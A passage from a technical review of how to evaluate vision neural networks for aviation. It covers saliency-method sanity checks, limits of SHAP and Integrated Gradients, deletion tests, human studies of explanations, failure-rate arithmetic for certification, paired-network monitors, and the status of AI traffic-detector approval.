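The other problem is that randomising the later layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output, so an accurate map leaves it blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead tested the methods by covering parts of images, the ranking reversed, and guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

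Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test closest to the runway task in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They explained both the predicted class and the box coordinates. They randomised the weights of three detectors and scored by eye how much the saliency maps changed, using 15 images. Higher scores mean the maps are more sensitive to the weights.

| Explanation method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
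|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to a plain gradient. A team therefore cannot assume that a method that passes on another network will pass on its own. The scores are tentative because they rest on visual judgement and few images. In their picture captions, Padmanabhan and colleagues describe Faster R-CNN as failing, but in the text they conclude that every method passes.

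Researchers still use randomisation tests but expect less of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats them as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one only to complement other measures. Passing such a test shows that a map depends on the model's weights in some way, but not that the map is right.

### Questions that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot settle

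Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the image $x$ and its average output for a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the baseline}$$

An attribution method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution its own effect would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

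These properties sound desirable, but they tie the attribution to the baseline, which may be far from the image in question. Suppose an approach image shows a bar of lights with brightness 0.5, and the baseline is a black image, with brightness 0. In three imaginary models, nothing except the lights can affect the column where the model places a corner:

| Model's behaviour | Column at 0 | Column at 0.4 | Column at 0.5 | Column at 0.6 | Attribution to the lights |
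|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lights | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Reacts strongly near 0.5 | 400 | 390 | 400 | 410 | 0 |
| Reacts only to much darker lights | 380 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 20 |

Every complete and linear method must give these attributions. An engineer who reads a zero as "the lights don't matter" is right about the first model but wrong about the second, where slightly brighter lights move the corner by 10 pixels. In the third model, the lights get a large attribution although small changes to them have no effect.

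Bilodeau and colleagues show that such cases exist for any two behaviours near an image, provided the family of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. Suppose an engineer uses the attribution to decide whether a model reacts to small changes in the lights. Over all possible models, the detection rate the engineer can guarantee is no higher than the worst false-alarm rate, so the guarantee is no better than guessing. The same applies to judging the direction of the effect, such as whether brighter lights would move the corner left or right.

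This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better, so the team trained ten networks on each of three image collections (digits, clothing and small photographs). They tested whether explanation methods correctly predicted if changing a pixel by up to a tenth of its range would affect the output, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, but so did plain gradients and two other local methods. On tables of data, such as chemical measurements of wine, the local methods sometimes did much better. Single pixels are a hard case, and engineers more often ask about whole objects. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but the image experiments tested only single pixels.

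The theorem does not cover plain gradients, occlusion or Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up in the required way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If the model's output cannot change too quickly, the chance of finding an effect after $n$ random trials on one feature is at least

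$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect of interest, $\delta$ the size of the permitted change and $L$ the model's Lipschitz constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five trials give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can change together, the same question takes roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. At 30 images per second that is about 11 minutes, which a developer can afford. But the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so engineers have to choose a specific change, such as dimming the whole bar of lights.

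*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed instead.

### What deletion tests measure

Deletion tests avoid some of these problems because they run the model on altered images. But the altered images are unlike the training data, so the model's score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because important evidence is missing.

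Suppose removing the quarter of the pixels that a map ranks highest lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3. If removing a random quarter lowers it to 0.5, only a third of the drop reflects the map's ranking. The altered image can also mislead the network. A black square over the approach lights adds four sharp edges, and a corner detector might place a runway corner on one of them. The predicted corner would then move even if the network had never used the lights.

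The replacement colour also affects the results of a deletion test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the test favours explanation methods whose internal baseline matches that colour. For example, a test that turns pixels black favours Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

One remedy is to fill the removed areas from a blurred copy of the image, as Binder and colleagues did, which keeps the picture closer to a natural one. Another, known as ROAR, is to retrain the network after each removal so that it adapts to incomplete images. But retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. If the original relied on the runway stripes and the test removes them, the new network may learn to use the lights instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and the stripes wrongly appear unimportant.

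Even a useless explanation can score above chance on a deletion test. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a network with entirely random weights scored slightly better than maps of random noise, probably because the network's architecture influences the result. A deletion score therefore needs at least two comparisons, one with a random order of removal and one with maps from a randomised network.

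### Predicting what a model will do

None of these tests involves people. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to learn how an image classifier behaves. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with other images. Some saw an attribution map with each study image, others saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching regions that did not depend on the model. Nobody saw maps while predicting, so a map could not give away the answer.

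In each of three tasks, about 240 participants tried to predict a model's answers. One model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. The table gives the share of answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

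| Explanation during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points for the model that relied on the background. For the leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image) and Integrated Gradients gave a statistically significant improvement. No method helped with the foxes.

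Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed there because they show which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the participant still doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

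Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people. If anything, the methods with better scores were slightly less useful. Engineers who choose an explanation method by its deletion score may therefore choose one that people learn little from.

### Catching a model's mistakes

A pilot or image analyst also has to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could do this using explanations, in 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited online. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and chose the right one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations.

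Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for a model that identifies birds believed 72.4% of its right predictions and 67.2% of its wrong ones. If an operator accepted predictions at the same rates from a model that is right on 95 of 100 images, they would accept about 69 right predictions and 3.4 wrong ones. Of the accepted predictions, 95.3% would be right, hardly better than the 95% from accepting everything, and the operator would have rejected 26 right predictions.

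The results were similar on the task with four options, where the explanations helped least when people needed to overrule the model. Participants chose the right bird 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues attribute the first result to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for reasons to believe what they see. This is plausible, but the studies had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the belief the maps caused. Some participants may have accepted most predictions without the maps. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the questions, because people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. That criticism mainly concerns another type of explanation in the studies, which compares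 parts of an image with training examples.

Both research teams tested laypeople for a few minutes. An experienced image analyst might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of an aircraft, and a pilot might learn over months when to distrust a display. Experts might also be quicker to accept an explanation that looks familiar. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would test domain experts or actual users in their normal setting. For a landing aid, that would mean testing pilots in a simulator, with and without the explanation, and including enough wrong position estimates to measure how many the pilots catch.

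### When agreement becomes a requirement

The Aerospace Corporation's main definition of interpretability is whether a user can understand and agree with an attribution. Suppose a landing network uses the painted edges in 70 of 100 images and the approach lights in the other 30. An accurate method highlights the edges 70 times and the lights 30 times, so an engineer who believes only the edges should matter agrees with 70 of its maps. The same engineer agrees with all 100 maps from an edge detector, because it highlights the painted edges even in the 30 images where the network used the lights.

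A requirement for 90% agreement would reject the accurate method and approve the edge detector, which contains no information about the network. The edge detector would still score 100% if the network's weights were random. If developers then adjust their explanations to raise the agreement score, the explanations move closer to what reviewers expect and further from what the network does.

People may also accept a less accurate model to get explanations that do not help them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies would choose a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. An operator with the same preference could choose a landing aid that makes more errors because its maps look convincing.

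Colin and colleagues' measure avoids this problem. Participants score well only by predicting what the model does, including its mistakes, whether or not they approve. The Aerospace Corporation's framework contains a similar measure called familiarity. Reviewers can still record whether they agree with each map, but a disagreement should lead to an investigation, not a lower score.

### Explanations during development, tests for approval

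The husky experiment supports the view that explanations are useful during development. Maps helped untrained people recognise, after a few images, that the model relied on the background, which is the same kind of fault as a landing network relying on approach lights. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* similarly describes explainability as a tool for investigating unexpected results, and adds that it helps regulators judge whether to trust a system.

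Others prefer to rely on measured performance. Durand and colleagues' certification argument treats the network as a black box, and AVSI concluded that a monitor could maintain adequate safety if it detects and intercepts out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough. Neither approach requires knowing why the network gave an answer. The experiments above support this position for approval and for use in flight, because a convincing map does not show that a prediction is right.

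The two positions conflict less if engineers treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. Suppose a map highlights the approach lights. The engineers edit the lights out of 500 images, filling the gaps with realistic ground, and find that a predicted corner moves by more than two pixels in 140 of them. They add training images from airports without approach lights, retrain the network and repeat the test. This time a corner moves that far in only six images. These counts are evidence about the network even if the map highlighted the lights by accident. Photographs of airports without approach lights would be better evidence because they need no editing.

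A map that gives the lights zero attribution deserves less weight. The example with three models shows that a model can still react strongly to the lights in that case, so the engineers would still have to run the test.

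## Can model measurements meet aviation's safety levels?

In the imaginary approach-light test, retraining reduced the failures to six in 500 images, or 1.2%. That would be a good result in development, but a safety engineer has to show that dangerous failures are far rarer. Most of the measurements described so far come from only a few hundred or a few thousand images.

### From consequences to failure rates

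Before a system is approved, engineers work out what would happen if each of its functions failed. The worse the consequence, the rarer the failure must be and the more rigorously the team must develop the software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) describes the five levels of rigour in the software standard DO-178C, which run from A, for catastrophic failures, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. The table adds the failure-rate limits that engineers usually apply to large airliners. The limits for small aircraft are generally less strict.

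| Severity | Typical consequence | Level | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | A | One in a billion flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries, or a crew close to its limits | B | One in 10 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew | C | One in 100,000 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | D | One in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | E | None |

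The required safety level depends on what the aircraft does with a prediction. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) consider three uses of a network that reads airport signs. A network that only shows the signs to a pilot who is looking out of the window anyway is level D. One that warns the crew or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission is level C. One that guides an aircraft that taxies by itself is level B or A.

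Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so DO-178C requires evidence about how software was developed instead of assigning it a failure rate. For example, engineers trace the code to the requirements it implements and check that their tests execute all of the code.

Engineers can learn little about a neural network from this evidence. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and a network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so one test image can execute all of its code. Level D omits the objectives that cause most of the difficulty, so the 2021 paper concludes that a network can already meet that level under existing standards. Higher levels require other evidence, and the obvious candidate is a large number of tests.

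### How many trials a failure rate takes

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Twenty flawless approaches, about as many as in the Florida landing trials, would therefore show only that the failure rate is below roughly 14%. To show a rate below one in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 in total if one fails.

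Showing that a network meets the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, requires three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years. The same fleet could collect the 300,000 hours needed for the major-failure limit in one year, with the network running in the background and its predictions recorded but not used. That is feasible for an airline that already has the cameras, but difficult for a company seeking its first approval. Retraining produces a new network, so, strictly speaking, the count of hours starts again.

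Simulated approaches cost less than real ones, and a team could run millions of them. But they support claims about real flights only to the extent that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the network fail. The gap between synthetic and laboratory images of spacecraft shows how uncertain it is that a simulator will do so.

The same arithmetic applies to the assumptions in a safety argument. Bruvik and colleagues base their protection levels on the assumption that the network gets each runway corner badly wrong once in 10,000 images. Confirming that rate would take about 30,000 independent images without such an error.

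### Why video frames are not trials

At 30 images per second, a camera takes 300,000 images in less than three hours. These images should not be counted as separate trials, because a strip of fresh asphalt that causes an error in one frame will probably cause errors in the next hundred.

If each approach contributes $m$ images, and $r$ is the correlation between failures in two images from the same approach, the test is worth roughly

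$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent images. An approach of three minutes has 5,400 images, so 300,000 images come from about 56 approaches. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 555 independent images, and a perfect result shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. With a correlation of 1, only the 56 approaches count, and the bound is about 5%. A test without failures cannot show which correlation is right, because it contains no failures to compare.

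Whole approaches can depend on each other too. Ten approaches to one airport on the same foggy morning share the runway, the light and the fog. A cautious team would count airports and weather conditions as well as approaches.

The unit of a requirement matters for the same reason. At 30 images per second, one wrong image in 100,000 is about one an hour. A filter that smooths successive position estimates may absorb a single wrong image, but a hundred in a row last more than three seconds, during which a light aircraft flying at 36 metres per second covers 120 metres. A limit on the share of wrong images doesn't distinguish a hundred scattered errors from a hundred in a row, so a landing system also needs a limit on how long an error may last.

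### Containing the network's errors

Many engineers conclude that the whole system should be safe even when a network is wrong, and that nobody should try to prove a single network safe enough. Suppose two networks with different designs each fail on one image in 1,000, and their failures are independent. Both will then fail on the same image once in a million images. Showing each network's failure rate takes about 3,000 trials, while showing the one-in-a-million rate directly takes about three million.

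A monitor compares the two outputs and withholds them if they disagree. This turns a wrong output into a missing one, which is less dangerous if something else can take over. While taxiing, the pilot can read the sign. A few seconds before touchdown in fog, the fallback has to be another instrument that is already running. The runway geometry check described earlier is a monitor of this type that uses a survey of the runway instead of a second network.

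### The runway-sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues built such a system for the level C use of their sign reader. Two networks run in parallel on images from a forward-facing camera, and the team made them as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which detects signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
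| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also specify different hardware and testers. The monitor forwards the first network's answer if both networks identify the same sign and their bounding boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

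Dmitriev and colleagues treat each network as level D but claim level C for the system, because the monitor should catch an error in either network. They examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network models instead of the final code on its target hardware, and justified five by the architecture. Those five include the objectives that networks cannot meet, such as tracing the design to requirements and measuring how well the tests cover it.

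The second network had an average precision of 100% on its test images, but this is limited evidence that it is safe. The requirements name three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, for 1,296 combinations in all. The table that traces images to these requirements lists 552 images, 48 of them with snow. Even if a network made no mistakes on 552 independent images, its error rate could be about 0.5%. All the images come from simulators.

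The overlap threshold is 0.32, which the team chose to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of the same size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width. That may be good enough for telling a pilot which sign is ahead, but the threshold follows from how often the operator wants an answer and not from how large an error is safe. The average overlap between the two networks' boxes was only 0.66. The team measured it on FlightGear images, and the second network had learned from X-Plane, so the change of simulator may explain part of the disagreement. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap, but the distribution it fits implies about 0.15.)

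Tests of stability and the detection of unfamiliar images are listed as future work. The case for level C therefore uses almost none of the measurements that the attributes require. It usefully shows that a team can organise the evidence to fit an existing standard, but it does not establish how often the system would misread a sign on a real taxiway.

Regulators may not accept the argument either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A and B, and will not lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system. That seems to leave little room for treating the two sign networks as level D. The exclusion of level A also rules out, for now, the hypothetical runway alignment system at that level that Paul and colleagues studied for the FAA.

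### Two networks that fail on the same images

The main objection to paired networks is that images that confuse one network are likely to confuse the other. If both networks rely on the same camera and the sun shines straight into it, writing them in different programming languages does not help.

Suppose 2% of images are hazy. Each network is wrong on 40% of the hazy images and 0.2% of the clear ones, so each is wrong on about 1% overall. If the failures were independent, both would be wrong on one image in 10,000. In fact both are wrong on

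$$0.02 \times 0.4^2 + 0.98 \times 0.002^2 \approx 0.0032$$

of the images, which is 32 times as many. Within haze and within clear weather, the networks still fail independently of each other. The shared difficulty of the hazy images is enough to remove most of the benefit.

More generally, if each network is wrong with probability $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong with probability $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$:

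| Correlation | Each wrong on 1 in 100 | Each wrong on 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both wrong on 1 in 10,000 | Both wrong on 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of pairing networks more when the networks are better. At a correlation of 0.1, the pair on the left fails together 11 times as often as it would if failures were independent, and the better pair on the right does so about 100 times as often.

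Two wrong answers reach the pilot only if they match. If one network reads a sign as "B" and the other as "D", the monitor withholds both. This is especially useful when there are many possible signs. But if dirt hides part of a letter, both networks may make the same mistake. And if neither network detects the sign, the monitor has no boxes to compare and the pilot gets no warning before the aircraft crosses the holding position, which is the failure the level C system is supposed to prevent.

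Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks fail on the same image, although this is easy to count with both networks and one labelled test set. The count would reveal whether the failures are strongly correlated. Confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million, however, would require three million independent images, and the second network was meant to avoid the need for so many. A safety case therefore has to support independence in other ways, such as by pairing the camera with a radar, which works on a different physical principle and has fewer weaknesses in common with the camera than two networks that share a camera have with each other.

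### When the attributes disagree

Stability, confidence and interpretability could also help contain errors, but a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. For example, Model B in the first section was perfectly stable and repeated its five mistakes on every brighter copy.

A model can be calibrated but unstable. Suppose a traffic detector classifies another aircraft as above or below the horizon in ten successive frames, each time with a confidence of 0.8, and is right in eight of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but the symbol on the pilot's display jumps back and forth across the horizon.

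A prediction can be wrong even when it has a clear explanation. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that an aircraft-detection network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. A plausible explanation is that its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon.

The attributes can also conflict. Averaging predictions over the last 30 frames makes a display steadier, but at 30 frames per second it delays the response to a real change by about half a second. In the verification competition described earlier, training a classifier to be provably stable against larger changes lowered its accuracy. A confidence threshold can make a stable model unstable in use. If the system accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.80, and the confidence varies between 0.79 and 0.81, the position estimate appears and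 disappears although the predicted corners hardly move. Stability tests should therefore also record each prediction's confidence and whether the system would have accepted it.

Engineers can use the result of one measurement to choose the next. For example, the explanation for the traffic cone suggests a test with cones, tents and other pointed objects. If the network is wrong on many of them, engineers can check whether its confidence is lower for those objects. If it is not, a confidence threshold will not catch this kind of mistake.

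### One score or several

A programme manager might prefer a single trust score, but averaging a model's scores can hide a dangerous weakness. A model that scores 0.99 for stability, 0.99 for interpretability and 0.51 for calibration has the same average as one that scores 0.83 on all three. Using the lowest score avoids this problem but still requires a common scale, and there is no natural way to convert between a displacement in pixels, a calibration error and a rate in bits per second.

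Risk provides a common unit. For an error to cause harm, the prediction has to be wrong, the system has to accept it, and the pilot or another instrument has to miss it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{wrong, accepted})$$

Multiplying values of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.05 gives one image in 20,000. Stability mostly affects the first factor, and useful confidence mostly affects the second. Explanations in the cockpit might affect the third, though the experiments with bird photographs give little reason to expect a large effect.

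The factors depend on each other, so a team cannot measure them separately and multiply the results. Suppose better confidence estimates halve the second factor to 0.05. If the remaining errors are the ones pilots find hardest to notice, the third factor may double to 0.10, and the risk stays the same. The last factor is also hard to measure. Of 100,000 independent images, the model would get 1,000 wrong, the system would accept 100 of those errors, and pilots would miss five. With only five cases, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twelve.

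This figure describes a whole system in one set of conditions. It doesn't cover much of what explanations are for, such as finding that a model relies on a shortcut before its first flight. The FAA seems to prefer separate requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA has discussed with industry: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Applicants would set a requirement for each one and show that the deployed system meets it. Sensitivity corresponds to stability and level of confidence is close to calibration, but nothing on the list corresponds to interpretability.

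Setting a separate minimum for each measurement and estimating the system's risk is more informative than combining the measurements into one score. If a system fails, the team can at least see which part of the argument was wrong.

### A traffic detector waiting for approval

An approved product would be the clearest test of these arguments. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. CAPA does not name the system. The most likely candidate is PilotEye, a camera system developed by the American manufacturer Avidyne and Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the Florida landing trials. It is designed to detect other aircraft, including gliders and drones that transmit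 no signal.

Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the application at the same time, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. The expected approval date has moved several times since. In July 2022, approval was expected in 2023, according to AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022). It was later expected in early 2025, according to Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. In June 2025, AIN (2025) gave the end of that year and reported that the regulators had completed two of their four audits. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA described certification as still under way.

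No approval appears to have been announced by early October 2026, although a regulator could list one in its register without a press release. The defence company Destinus bought Daedalean in January 2026. Its announcement (Destinus, 2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, and says that civil work will continue while defence work speeds up. AVweb's report on EASA's AI conference in September described new rules and prototypes but no approved airborne system.

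In July 2026, EASA also approved a system that warns of runway overruns on Embraer's E2 airliners. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had expected EASA's first AI approvals to include systems of this kind. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that the Embraer system uses the aircraft's speed, weight, flaps and braking and the state of the runway to calculate whether enough distance remains. The article mentions neither machine learning nor a camera, so the approval is no evidence that a vision model has met EASA's requirements.

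The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, the pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion, and the network processes no images. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the agreed method but do not report an approved product.

The public information about the evidence for PilotEye mostly concerns the certification process. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told the journalist Scerri in 2025 that the company had developed a certification method with both regulators. The company's second joint study with EASA, which covered the system safety assessment, used visual traffic detection as its example, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). An outsider cannot determine from a method and a case study how often the detector misses an aircraft.

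PilotEye has an easier task than a landing system because it is meant for level C and adds to the pilot's lookout and existing traffic warnings, most of which depend on radio signals. Cameras and radios fail for different reasons, so the combination is dissimilar. The camera is less dissimilar from the pilot's eyes, because haze and low sun hide a glider from both. A convincing safety case would need measurements of how often the camera misses the aircraft that pilots also miss.
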